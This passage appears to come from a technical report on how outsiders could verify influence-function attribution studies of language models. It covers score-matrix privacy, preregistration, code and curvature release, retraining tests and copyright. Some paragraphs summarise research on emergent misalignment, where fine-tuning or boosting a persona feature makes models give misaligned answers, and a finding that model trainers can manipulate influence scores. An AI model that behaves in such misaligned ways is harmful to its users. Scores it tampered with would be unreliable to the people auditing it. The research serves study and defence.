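An influence score depends only on the query, the document's text and the model with its curvature data. If everything but the text is public, anyone who has a document can calculate its 80 scores and search the released matrix for a matching row. A match means the document was in the pool and, if the developer was honest about the pool, in the training corpus. Removing the names doesn't prevent this, because the scores identify the document.

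A match would be much better evidence that a text was in the corpus than the membership tests on model weights, which have no reliable false positive rate. Anyone could estimate the false positive rate for matches by calculating rows for newly written texts, which shouldn't match anything. Matches might help a publisher show that its work was used, but they could also reveal that a patient's hospital letter was in the corpus.

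To find a match, a person searching for their text has to cut it in the same places as the developer did, although with pieces of 512 tokens there are at most 512 starting points to try. A missing row is weak evidence that a piece was not in the corpus, because the pool is only a sample. If the corpus contained a trillion tokens, any given piece would have a chance of about 1 in 400 of being in a pool of 2.5 billion. A publisher with 100,000 pieces in the corpus would still find about 250 of them.

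Guessing unknown text from influence scores is slower than guessing it from a list of hashes, because each guess requires a pass through the model. At ten guesses a second, trying all billion possible patient numbers in a letter would take about three years on one machine. But unlike hashes, the scores may be nearly correct when the guess is nearly correct, so an attacker could perhaps improve a guess step by step.

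Developers can try to blur the rows in three ways:

Moderate rounding saves space but gives hardly any protection. If the developer replaced each score with one of ten equally common levels, eight unrelated columns would still have 100 million possible combinations, or 20 for every document in the pool. Scores for different factual questions have almost no correlation with one another, so Cohere's 40 factual columns would be more than enough to tell the documents apart.

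**Noise.** The developer could add a random number to every score. If the noise varied as much as the scores, it would halve every correlation, so the 0.32 between slope questions would become 0.16. Readers could correct for this if they knew the amount of noise. But an attacker would have 80 noisy scores to compare. By a standard formula for noisy signals, each column would carry about half a bit of information. If the columns were independent, they would carry 40 bits in total, and 22 are enough to pick out one row in 5 million. The highest scores would also stand out above the noise, and they belong to the documents people are most likely to look for.

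**Withholding columns.** Releasing only two columns, with a hundred levels in each, would give 10,000 combinations. About 500 documents would share each one, so a match would mean very little. But readers could check only one of the 3,160 pairwise correlations among the 80 queries, and the top scores would lose most of their detail.

Keeping the weights or the curvature data private works better than any of these, because outsiders then can't calculate a row at all. Cohere's matrix would be fairly safe to publish for this reason. The weights it has released come from a later stage of training, and whether they would give scores close enough to match is an open question. But the same secrecy would mean that only an auditor with access to the model could do the spot checks. A developer that publishes the matrix also can't safely release the weights later, because it can't recall copies of the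 matrix already downloaded.

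## Query sets fixed before the results are known

A developer can score hundreds of queries and publish only those that show a pattern. The resulting score matrix can mislead readers even if it passes every spot check.

Suppose the developer in the invented study wants to show that its model calculates percentages by drawing on documents that show the method. It counts a query as a success if at least three of the top ten documents show the method. If 8.7% of the documents in the pool do so, a ranking unrelated to the query would still succeed about 5% of the time, so one success on one query would be decent evidence. But if the developer tries 20 independent query sets, each with a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 60 sets, it is 95%.

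Real query sets overlap, because similar questions tend to have similar top documents, and this lowers the chance of a false success somewhat. Readers who knew about all 20 attempts could also correct for them by accepting only a pattern that luck produces 0.25% of the time, which would bring the chance of at least one false success among the 20 back to about 5%. The harm comes from readers not knowing how many attempts there were.

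A developer can also try many analyses of the same queries. It could rank documents by raw or adjusted scores, read the top 50, 100 or 500, and count every question or only those the model answered correctly, which makes 12 combinations. Ruis and colleagues found that the choice of which questions to count changed one of their results. For the smaller model, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for mathematical questions than for factual ones, but only when they left out the questions the model got wrong. They reported both versions, but a less careful team could have reported only one.

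Preregistration limits this freedom. The developer publishes its queries, analysis and predictions, with a date, before any results exist.

### What to write down

| Item | What the developer registers | What it could otherwise do after seeing results |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Every prompt, including the controls | Drop the questions that spoil the pattern |
| Completions | The exact text, and the settings that produced it | Generate new answers until the wording suits |
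| Model checkpoint | A hash of the weights of each version it uses | Try several versions and report one |
| Pool sampling rule | How many documents to draw, and how | Draw another pool |
| Normalisation | Which form of the score each result uses | Switch to the form that favours the conclusion |
| Documents read | How far down each ranking to go | Stop just above a document containing the answer |
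| Labelling instructions | The labels, and the wording given to whoever applies them | Redefine "shows the method" |
| Predictions | The expected result, as a number where possible | Present a surprise as expected |
| Refutation | The result that would count against the claim | Explain a failure away |

Most of these take a line or two to describe. Ruis and colleagues, for example, built their pool by going through the training data in order and drawing six documents at random from each batch.

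Labelling instructions are harder to get right in advance. When Ruis and colleagues had Command R+ label the top 500 documents, it applied the label "reasoning traces", meant for documents that explain step by step how to reach an answer, to almost everything. The team discarded those results. This was fair, and it went against their own interest, since the label would have suggested that nearly all the top documents contained the kind of reasoning they were looking for. But readers usually can't tell whether such a decision was fair or convenient. A trial on a few hundred documents from outside the pool would have exposed the problem before registration.

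Predictions matter most, and the stricter test that Ruis and colleagues applied to their correlations shows why. These are the shares of same-type question pairs that passed it:

- Slopes, larger model: 73%
- Slopes, smaller model: 63%
- Two-step arithmetic, smaller model: 44%
- Linear equations, larger model: 18%

The team presents the pattern as holding in three of the four cases. If they had registered a threshold of 40% of pairs in advance, three cases would have passed, but only two would have passed at 50%. Both thresholds are reasonable, and nobody can now say which one the team would have chosen.

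Ruis and colleagues also found that, for the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated for mathematical questions than for factual ones. This conflicts with the view in their introduction, which describes retrieval as relying on a limited set of specific documents and generalisation as drawing a little from each of many. They acknowledge that one would perhaps expect the opposite result, and suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it. That may well be right, but they came up with the explanation after seeing the result. If they had registered concentration as a test, readers would count it as a failed prediction alongside the ones that succeeded.

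### How Cohere's team chose its questions

For the mathematical questions, Ruis and colleagues tested each model on 100 trial questions of each type and kept the types where it got at least 80% right. They avoided questions whose working involved fractions. They used only linear equations with positive answers, because the larger model would not otherwise have reached 80%.

The team chose the factual questions differently, picking 40 for each model, half that the model answered correctly and half that it got wrong, so they could study failures of recall as well as successes. Sixteen questions were the same for both models.

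Memory limited the researchers to about 80 main questions at once. Of the 20 control questions for each model, ten imitate factual questions and ten imitate mathematical ones. One gives the tallest mountain on the planet Zog as Wirtu, at 29,029 feet, followed by a request for the tallest mountain and its height. Another gives the number of kids in a bus as 21, followed by a question about how many kids are in the bus.

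The team could have registered most of this without running anything, including the 80% threshold, the number of questions of each type, the half-and-half rule, the ban on fractions, and the number and style of the controls. A rough memory calculation would have given the limit of about 80.

Other choices needed pilot runs, because nobody could know in advance which types of question would pass the threshold, which facts each model would get wrong, or that the linear equations would need a restriction. The completions also had to come from the models. But these pilots involve only the models' answers and no influence scores, so they can't reveal whether the study will succeed. A developer can therefore register in two stages. It first publishes the selection rules and runs the pilots. Then, before scoring any documents, it publishes the resulting questions and completions, along with the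 types of question that failed.

The controls are the only item whose timing matters a lot, because a developer that writes them after seeing the main correlations can choose ones that it expects to behave differently. Ruis and colleagues say they tested their controls by "repeating the entire experiment", which doesn't show whether they wrote the controls before or after seeing those correlations.

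Registering the rule that each model should fail half its factual questions might also have drawn attention to a side effect. The larger model answers more questions correctly, so the team had to find more obscure ones to make it fail half the time. One asked what year the Beinecke Library opened, which the model got right. Ruis and colleagues think this greater obscurity is why they found answers among the top documents for fewer of the larger model's factual questions. That gap is therefore weak evidence of how the models differ. Comparing them on the 16 questions they share would be fairer, though the sample is small.

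### The order of publication

The things a developer can publish support one another only if it publishes them in the right order. In the invented study, the order would be as follows.

1. Commit to the corpus. The developer publishes a Merkle root and the number of documents. Once someone asks for 15% of 80, it can no longer delete the tax leaflet and report that the answer was nowhere in the corpus.
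2. Release the model or commit to it. The developer publishes the weights or a salted hash of them. It can no longer run the queries on ten checkpoints and report the best, or train the model further on percentage worksheets to raise their scores.
3. Fix the queries. The developer publishes its registration. It can no longer drop questions, change the analysis or rewrite its predictions.
4. Score. The developer uses a public random number, announced after the registration, to draw the pool from the committed corpus, and then runs the registered code. It can no longer redraw the pool until the leaflet is missing, or write questions to suit documents that it already knows are in the pool.
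5. Commit to the scores. The developer publishes the score matrix, or a Merkle root of its rows. It can no longer correct false rows after learning which ones an auditor will check.
6. Open the documents. The developer publishes the top documents and a random control sample, with inclusion proofs. It can no longer swap in a more persuasive document, because each one has to match a committed row and a committed text.

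To prove the order, the developer can include the hash of each publication in the next. An independent archive can supply the dates.

The weakest point is between scoring and committing to the scores, when the developer can still lower the leaflet's score. A short deadline makes this harder, but only spot checks can catch it.

### Registering after a private run

A registration proves only that the plan existed on a certain date. A developer with a private corpus could secretly try 20 query sets, register the one that worked as a prediction, and then run it again in public. Outsiders couldn't tell this from an honest study.

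The compute needed to test many query sets offers some protection against choosing one after seeing the results, but less than it used to. With the method that Ruis and colleagues used, each new batch of queries requires another pass through the documents. But a developer with a store of document gradients, like the one that Chang and colleagues built, could try 20 query sets with little more compute than one requires.

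The best reply to the objection is to let outsiders supply the queries, and the same store makes this practical. After the developer has committed to the corpus and the model, several outsiders send in questions by a deadline. The developer runs the committed model on them, then publishes and scores the completions. Its earlier private trials help it little, because it didn't know what the outsiders would ask.

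Having outsiders submit the questions works only if they are independent. A friend of the developer could send in questions the developer had already tested, and a publisher would probably ask about its own books, so the results would show little about the model in general. Some questions will also be too hard for the model, which the developer can handle by registering a rule like the 80% threshold and applying it before scoring.

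In the scoring method that Chang and colleagues designed, a document's score for one query depends on which other queries are in the set. The method's curvature estimate mixes gradients from the training data with gradients from the queries, to discount whatever the queries have in common, such as their template. The queries had a weight of 0.90 in one set of experiments and 0.99 in another. Adding outsiders' questions could therefore change the scores for the other queries, so the developer has to register both the weight and the queries that go into the estimate.

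If no suitable outsiders are available, the developer can publish a long list of questions, wait for a public random number that it doesn't control, and use that number to pick the questions it will score. For two-step arithmetic, it could list all 16,000 questions of the form (a + b) × c or (a − b) × c with numbers from 1 to 20. Suppose the claimed pattern holds for only a tenth of them. A developer choosing by hand would have 1,600 suitable questions and could publish 20 that all show the pattern. If a random number chose the 20, the chance that at least half of them would show it is about 7 in a million.

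The list of queries has to be complete or come from someone else, because a developer could otherwise test many questions in private and list only the successes. For factual questions, Chang and colleagues give a near example of how to do this. From a public dataset of 1.2 million facts covering 97 kinds of relation, such as the country a place is in, they drew 5,415 at random under stated rules. The rules balanced rare and common facts, reduced the number of frequent answers such as "USA" and limited the number of facts that all their models got wrong. If a developer published the sampling program first and then took its random seed from a lottery, anyone with the models' answers could rerun the draw and get the same questions.

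A developer that draws its queries at random can still choose the family of questions to draw from. If its private trials showed the pattern for slopes but not for linear equations, it could register a draw of slope questions. The finding would be sound, but readers should apply it only to slopes, even if the headline is about reasoning.

### Does registration change results?

A developer could also register 20 studies and report only the one that succeeded. Psychologists have a format that prevents this, the Registered Report. Reviewers assess the plan, and if they approve it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. Authors can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval.

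In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

*Registered reports* compares 35 ordinary parapsychology papers with 25 early Registered Reports. Most scientists believe that extrasensory perception and psychokinesis don't exist. If they are right, about 5% of the tests should be statistically significant by chance. In the ordinary papers, 28.4% of 232 tests were significant. In the Registered Reports, 8.4% of 131 tests were, and the margin of error includes 5%.

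Ordinary preregistration, without the promise to publish, has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding Registered Reports, with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others, though the preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116.

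The two kinds of comparison differ in more than the promise to publish. Scheel and colleagues counted only the first hypothesis in each paper, which is usually the one the authors care about most, while van den Akker and colleagues counted many more results per paper. Researchers also choose whether to register, and those who do may be more careful or may save the format for risky ideas. Even so, the promise to publish probably explains a good part of the gap, since an ordinary preregistration does nothing to get a failed study published. A developer that wants the stronger effect should announce a date by which it will publish its results, whatever they are. It should also register its plans as readable text, because if it published only hashes, it could later reveal only the plan that worked.

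A team can still change its plan after registering it. Van den Akker and colleagues departed from theirs when they realised that including hypotheses that predicted no effect made the comparison unfair. They reported both the planned and the revised analysis, and the change made no difference to the result. Registered Reports can also include exploratory analyses added after the data are collected. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared Registered Reports with similar ordinary papers. They rated the Registered Reports as more rigorous and found no difference in novelty.

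Machine learning researchers have tried preregistration on a small scale. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) argued in *The pre-registration experiment* that their field rewards beating the best existing score at the expense of other kinds of progress. They organised a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, to try preregistration as an alternative. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* contains 23 papers on subjects such as video generation and hand poses, none with a title about training data attribution. The organisers of a follow-up workshop at NeurIPS in 2021 wrote that the field still had little experience of preregistration. The reproducibility statement in Ruis and colleagues' paper doesn't mention a preregistration.

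Attribution studies would suit the format well, because choosing the queries takes little work and scoring the documents takes a lot of computation. Reviewers could have asked Ruis and colleagues to set a threshold for their correlations, or to use the same factual questions for both models, before the team computed gradients for 5 million documents.

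## Code, model weights and curvature data

A registered plan can specify the scoring method, but two programs that follow the same plan can still rank documents differently. If the developer releases its code, outsiders can see how it calculated the scores. If it also releases the weights and curvature data, they can repeat the calculation on the developer's own model.

### What code alone allows

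Anyone with the code can check it for bugs and run it on a public model and corpus. They can also see implementation choices that papers often leave out or describe vaguely.

Attribution scores depend on which layers are included. Ruis and colleagues scored only the feed-forward layers of Cohere's models and treated the attention layers, which move information between words, as fixed. If a document affected an answer mainly through attention, the document's score would be too low. They state their choice of layers in the paper, but if a paper left this out, readers would need the code to find out.

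Another is damping, a small number that programs add to the curvature before inverting it. The curvature is close to zero in many directions, and dividing by such small values would produce very large scores. Suppose the query gradient is 3, the document gradient is −2 and the curvature is 0.01. The score is 600 without damping, 300 with damping of 0.01 and about 55 with damping of 0.1. If the curvature is 4, the score is about 1.5 in all three cases. Ruis and colleagues report a damping factor of 0.1, which could mean adding 0.1 itself or a tenth of the layer's average curvature. They refer readers to Grosse and colleagues' paper for the definition, but one line of their code would show which they used.

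Methods that compress gradients also have a projection size, the number of values they keep per gradient. Min and colleagues tried three sizes for TRAK, a widely used method of this kind, and measured how well its predictions correlated with the results of actual retraining. The correlation was 0.12 with 128 values, −0.08 with 256 and −0.10 with 512. Keeping more values should preserve more information, so part of this drop is probably noise, but a developer could pick whichever size gave the result it preferred.

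The name of a method can be ambiguous. TRAK starts from the loss that Yu and colleagues preferred, then applies a correction that brings the gradients back towards those of the usual loss. Yu and colleagues dropped this correction, so a developer that writes only "we used TRAK" hasn't told readers whether it did the same.

Code doesn't show that the developer ran that program on its private model, or that it ran it with the settings in the file.

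### Cohere's comparison with public code

Ruis and colleagues couldn't release their code because it is part of a larger internal system at Cohere, so they compared it with Kronfluence, the public program they had based it on. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, on Wikitext-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, and used both programs to score the 4,656 training documents against 32 validation passages. The correlation between the two programs' scores, averaged over the passages, was 0.993. The supplement lists the top three documents for each passage with both programs' scores, so an outsider who repeats the fine-tuning can also check a small part of the Cohere program's results.

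This is strong evidence that the two programs implement the same formula. It is much weaker evidence about the published scores, because the team compared the full version of its code, and a cheaper version scored the 5 million documents. The cheaper version has two shortcuts:

- It compresses the query gradients so that they all fit in memory.
- It splits each curvature matrix into blocks along the diagonal and sets everything outside them to zero. The smaller model has two blocks per matrix and the larger one has four.

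On GPT-2, the scores from compression alone had a correlation of 0.96 with those from the full version. Using two blocks as well lowered the correlation to 0.95, and using four lowered it to 0.93. The larger Cohere model has about 280 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and the shortcuts may work better or worse at that size.

The GPT-2 test also used a single model throughout, whereas Cohere's scores mix the base model with the instruction-tuned one. Mixing them assumes that a small change to the base model's parameters would remain unchanged after fine-tuning. Neither correlation tests that assumption, but an outsider could test it on a small public model.

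### The public tools

At the time of Cohere's study, Kronfluence could not handle models above about 1 billion parameters. Its project page, *Influence Functions with (Eigenvalue-corrected) Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, lists support for convolutional layers and for linear layers, which contain most of a language model's weights. Kronfluence has a stable release, version 1.0.0.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much broader open-source library for very large models and pretraining datasets, which can store gradients on disk for later queries. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that develops the library, lists EK-FAC, TrackStar and several newer methods as supported, and claims that it scales to models with more than 70 billion parameters. If so, the size of Cohere's larger model no longer stops outsiders from running the method.

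The library also makes it easier to release each step of a study. Bergson's *Influence Functions & Preconditioners* describes a separate command for calculating the curvature, with a choice of approximations and with damping as one of the usual settings. A developer could publish the commands, settings and saved output of each step, and outsiders could rerun any step whose inputs they have.

Outsiders can't run some attribution methods with only the final weights. Bergson's *MAGIC Attribution* explains that MAGIC, for example, saves a checkpoint at every training step, then works backwards through the checkpoints to find out how each training example affected the result.

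### Adding one item at a time

Suppose the developer in the invented study has already released its code. It now adds the other items in turn.

With the exact checkpoint, outsiders can ask the model for 15% of 80, check that it answers "12", and calculate the probability of that answer and the query gradient. They can also try nineteen other percentage questions and score any public text, although they have to estimate the curvature themselves. A later checkpoint isn't a substitute, because further training changes the parameters and therefore the gradients.

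With the exact text of the retrieved worksheet and tip calculator, outsiders can calculate how well each document's gradient matches the query's. But accounting for curvature can reverse their ranking. In a model with two parameters, for example, the query gradient might be (1, 1), the worksheet's (−3, 0) and the tip calculator's (0, −2). Without curvature, the worksheet scores 3 and the tip calculator 2. If the curvature is 30 in the first direction and 10 in the second, the scores become 0.1 and 0.2.

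Adding the curvature data lets outsiders recompute the published scores, apart from small rounding differences. This takes fairly little compute, because ten documents for each of 80 queries require at most 800 document gradients, compared with 5 million for Cohere's whole pool.

Curvature data takes up more space than the model. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, EK-FAC stores a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix for the inputs, a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix for the outputs and a 1,000 × 4,000 table of corrections. That makes 21 million values for a layer with 4 million weights. Ruis and colleagues estimated about 70 billion values for the smaller of their two models and 320 billion for the larger. At 32 bits per value, these would take up about 280 gigabytes and 1.3 terabytes. They used the same 100,000 training documents to estimate the values for both models.

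A developer could also falsify the curvature data. If it swapped the 30 and the 10 in the example above, the worksheet would score 0.3 and the tip calculator 0.07, and anyone who repeated the calculation would get the same scores. Outsiders with the weights can guard against this by estimating the curvature from public text and checking for large differences from the developer's data. It also helps if the developer commits to the curvature data before it chooses the queries.

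| Released so far | What becomes checkable | What stays on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The method, its settings and its behaviour on public models | That the developer ran it |
| + exact checkpoint | Answers, their probabilities, and how the model responds to new queries | The published scores |
| + retrieved documents | How well the gradients match | The curvature's effect on size and order |
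| + curvature data | The scores of the published documents | Membership, the pool and any document missing from the list |

If the developer releases everything in the table, outsiders can score documents of their own choosing. If a public worksheet scored far above the developer's top document, outsiders could reasonably ask whether it was in the corpus and, if so, why the developer didn't list it. The release would also let them search a published score matrix for texts they hold.

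Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, found that whoever trains a small model can tamper with its influence scores while losing little accuracy. An outsider who recomputed the scores from that model's weights would get the same tampered scores. A match therefore shows that the scores follow from the weights, but not that the developer trained the model honestly.

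### Which of Cohere's scores an outsider could reproduce

Cohere has published weights only for a later version of the larger model than the two used to produce its scores, and none for the smaller model.

| Target | What is missing | What an outsider would get |
|---|---|---|
| The GPT-2 scores behind the 0.993 | The fine-tuned GPT-2 weights | A close match, after repeating the fine-tuning |
| The larger model's probabilities for its answers | The instruction-tuned weights | Probabilities from a later model |
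| The larger model's scores for released documents | Both earlier sets of weights, the curvature data and any redacted text | A related score from a later model |
| Any score for the smaller model | All its weights and curvature data | Nothing |
| The rankings | All of the above, and the 5 million documents | Nothing |

So the only scores an outsider could closely reproduce are the ones for GPT-2, which appear nowhere in the paper's main findings.

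An outsider could still roughly test the larger model by estimating the public model's curvature from web text, then scoring the released slope documents and a few thousand random web pages of the same length against the 20 slope questions. If the slope documents scored much higher than the random pages, this would be moderate evidence for Cohere's finding. If they didn't, the result would be hard to interpret, because the later training, the substitute curvature, the redactions or the outsider's code could be the reason.

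### Testing scores by retraining

Recomputing a score confirms the number, but doesn't show that it predicts anything. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests this by retraining. The tester draws random subsets of the training data, trains a new model on each with the same recipe and measures how well each model does on the query. For each subset, the tester also adds up the influence scores of its documents to get a prediction. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the results:

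ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of subsets and d is the difference between a subset's two ranks. Suppose the developer in the invented study trains five small models, each on five of the ten documents in its pool, and measures the log probability of "12" as the answer to "What is 15% of 80?"

| Documents kept | Sum of scores | Log probability after retraining | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
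|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 0.12 | −1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0.08 | −1.6 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 4, 6, 9, 10 | 0.05 | −1.4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 | 0.03 | −2.3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 0.00 | −2.0 | 5 | 4 |

Four subsets are one place out, so Σd² is 4 and the LDS is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

Real figures are much lower. Min and colleagues used the LDS to compare four methods on their 50-million-parameter model, with a pool of 10 billion tokens and five sets of questions on science, logic and common knowledge. The last column gives the share of test items with a correlation above zero, which would be about 50% by chance.

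| Method | How it scores documents | Average LDS | Above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Shared keywords | 0.051 | 53% |
| TRAK | Compressed gradients, adjusted for curvature | 0.118 | 59% |
| TracIn | Gradient matches added up over several checkpoints | 0.174 | 65% |
| GRASP | Compressed final-layer signals, with an allowance for overlap between documents | 0.361 | 92% |

The comparison includes the team's own method, GRASP, but not EK-FAC, which Anthropic and Cohere used. Even GRASP's result is modest, as it correctly predicted which of two subsets would give the better model 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

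Its 0.361 is also a correlation for whole sets of questions. On the science questions, GRASP scored 0.42 for the set but averaged only 0.22 for individual questions. Attribution findings are usually about one answer, so the lower figure is more relevant. GRASP also scored lower when less data was removed, with 0.50 on subsets that kept half of the data and 0.21 on subsets that kept 99%, probably because such similar subsets produce models that differ mostly by chance. A claim about ten documents in a corpus of billions concerns a far smaller change than either.

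The LDS also ignores the size of the scores, so it wouldn't expose a bug that multiplied them all by ten.

A developer could run this test on a small model and publish the result to support a study of a large one. A good result would show that the method, and perhaps the developer's code, can predict which data matter to a model of that size. It would not validate the developer's pool or its choice of which documents to show. The results also may not apply to the large model, since Grosse and colleagues found that larger models draw on documents that are more abstractly related to the query.

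Min and colleagues released their code, but internal data-governance rules prevent them from sharing the pretraining corpus or the results for individual documents. Other researchers can therefore run GRASP on their own data but can't check the reported 0.361.

Ruis and colleagues ran a different retraining test, closer to their own study in size. They fine-tuned Command 2, an earlier 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, on 8,000 reading comprehension questions. They then removed 2,000 questions, fine-tuned again five times and measured accuracy on 50 validation questions. Average accuracy was 57% after removing questions at random, 38% after removing those with the highest influence, and 43% after removing those ranked highest by a simple gradient match. On a multiple-choice dataset, removing 2,500 of 10,000 questions by the same three methods gave 81%, 74% and 79%, respectively.

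These results are decent evidence that Cohere's method finds influential data in a model of that size. But the team tested it on fine-tuning data and removed a quarter of the examples at a time. They describe a similar test on pretraining data as "incredibly computationally expensive", so it remains an assumption that the method also works for pretraining data.

### Open corpora as substitutes

Outsiders who can't get the private corpus can search a public one instead. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did this for four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, whose developers publish the weights but not the pretraining data. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one narrow field starts to behave badly in others.

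The team used sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. They looked for features that became stronger in misaligned models, then turned up individual features in well-behaved models to see whether this caused misalignment. Turning up one feature in the largest Gemma model made 62% of its answers misaligned. They then took one million web documents from Dolma 3, the corpus that Ai2 published with its OLMo 3 models, and ranked them by how strongly they activated each harmful feature. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

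Readers can look up these documents and search the rest of the pool for rival explanations, which Cohere's readers cannot do. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether any of the documents were in the four models' training data, although they think the real corpora are probably similar, since all draw heavily on web crawls. They also acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. A document that activates a feature strongly may not have helped to create it, because features can also respond to text the model wasn't trained on.

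The fine-tuning experiments support part of the team's account. For 21 of 23 features, fine-tuning a model on the top 1,000 documents strengthened the feature. But the human-written documents didn't reliably make the models misaligned, even when reformatted as questions and answers. Questions and answers that another model wrote from the same material produced misalignment in up to 10% of responses, compared with 4% when the material came from random documents. So the subject matter has some effect, but so does the wording or format. The experiments don't show which documents created the features during pretraining.

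The sample also contains the same number of documents from each of 24 topics, which helps cover rare subjects but doesn't match the mix in any real corpus. If villains from entertainment sites dominate a list drawn from such a sample, that is weak evidence of how much those sites influenced the models.

Outsiders could instead test Cohere's finding on a different model and corpus. Cohere has published all its questions, so they could put the slope questions to an OLMo model and score documents from OLMo's public training data. They could check every step, from the text of each document to the ranking. If documents that show how to calculate a slope again ranked highest, and the answers again hardly appeared, it would be more plausible that Cohere's models learned the same way. That result still wouldn't confirm that the particular documents Cohere showed had any influence. If the pattern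 failed to appear, Cohere could fairly reply that a different model had learned from different data.

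## Copyright and contract limits on release

Most of the text in a web corpus belongs to someone other than the developer. In the invented study, a school publisher might own the worksheet, a reference publisher the encyclopedia entry and a poet the poem. Even if the developer had the right to copy all three for training, it may have no right to print them in an appendix, because copyright law treats each act of copying separately.

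### Training on a text and printing it

In the US, the main defence for both acts is fair use, which lets people copy protected work without permission in some circumstances. Courts consider why someone copied the work, what kind of work it is, how much they copied and whether the copying hurts sales of the original. The leading AI rulings deal with training and the copies that developers collected for it, so it is somewhat uncertain how they apply to attribution evidence.

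US courts have reached different conclusions about AI training, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on books was fair use, but he did not excuse the copies Anthropic had downloaded from pirate websites. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the plaintiffs had no meaningful evidence that Meta's models would flood the market for their books. He added that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on headnotes, the short case summaries written for its competitor Westlaw. The court noted that ROSS's tool could not generate new text, so the ruling doesn't decide the chatbot cases.

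A developer that prints the worksheet to support a claim about it has a good argument about the purpose of its use, since it is commenting on the worksheet and not selling it to schools. But readers of the appendix receive the worksheet, whereas users of the model normally don't, and developers rely heavily on that difference. In the litigation against OpenAI, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) argues that courts should judge how transformative training is by the model's outputs under realistic conditions. That argument would do little to support an appendix of verbatim documents.

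The amount of text released matters too. A 512-token piece is about 380 words, which is under half a percent of a long novel but the whole of many recipes, poems and short news reports. Ruis and colleagues would have to publish 40,000 query-document pairs to let readers check the negative half of the Cohere finding. If no document appeared twice, the documents would total about 15 million words, the length of 150 novels.

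The ROSS ruling makes large releases riskier when courts weigh harm to the market for the original. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) explains that the Third Circuit counted harm to a potential market for licensing headnotes as training data, even though Westlaw's owner had not licensed them to others. The two California judges had refused to count such lost licence fees. If other courts follow the Third Circuit, a developer that posted its pool of 5 million documents would be giving away training data that others might have paid for, whereas quoting ten passages would hardly affect that market.

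ROSS also lost because it took more than it needed. It copied headnotes when the court rulings were free to use, and the National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* quotes the court's reply that "ease is not a justification for copying." A court might object similarly if a developer reprinted a full page when it could have cited a Common Crawl record, although the court may accept that links decay and readers need the text.

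### Quotation and research in Europe

EU law has no general fair use defence, so a developer has to release material under a listed exception. The 2001 Copyright Directive lets member states permit quotation for purposes such as criticism or review. The public must already have had lawful access to the work, the quotation can be no longer than its purpose requires, and the person quoting must name the source and author unless this is impossible. The UK has a similar exception for fair quotation.

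The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rules strictly. In 2009 it held that even eleven words can infringe if they express the author's own creativity, so no length is automatically safe. In a 2019 case about a two-second music sample, it held that a quotation must enter into a dialogue with the quoted work. Grosse and colleagues' shaded passages, published with a discussion of why each one scored highly, fit that description well, but 500 documents released without comment probably don't.

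A developer who prints a passage but hides its source to avoid a dispute with the owner may lose the copyright exception that would have protected the quotation, because that exception requires naming the source.

The research exceptions in the EU and UK cover only non-commercial purposes. Under the 2001 directive, whether a purpose is commercial depends on the activity, and the organisation's structure and funding are not decisive. Company researchers are therefore not automatically excluded, but a company studying a model it sells would struggle to show that its purpose is non-commercial.

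### Keeping and sharing copies for mining

Text and data mining is automated analysis of text or data to find patterns, trends or correlations. Computing influence scores fits that definition reasonably well. European law allows copying for mining but is much less explicit about showing those copies to anyone who wants to check the results.

| Rule | Who can rely on it | Keeping copies | Sharing copies |
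|---|---|---|---|
| EU 2019 directive, Article 3 | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions with lawful access | For scientific research, including verifying results, in secure storage | No right to publish them |
| EU 2019 directive, Article 4 | Anyone with lawful access, unless the rights holder has opted out | For as long as the mining requires | No right to publish them |
| UK 1988 Act, section 29A | Anyone with lawful access, for non-commercial research | For that research only | Only with the copyright owner's permission |

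Of these, only Article 3 mentions verification. German law goes further and lets non-commercial researchers show the copies they made for text and data mining to individual outsiders checking the quality of the research. A university that trained its own model could use these rules to keep its corpus for later checks and, in Germany, to show it to a reviewer.

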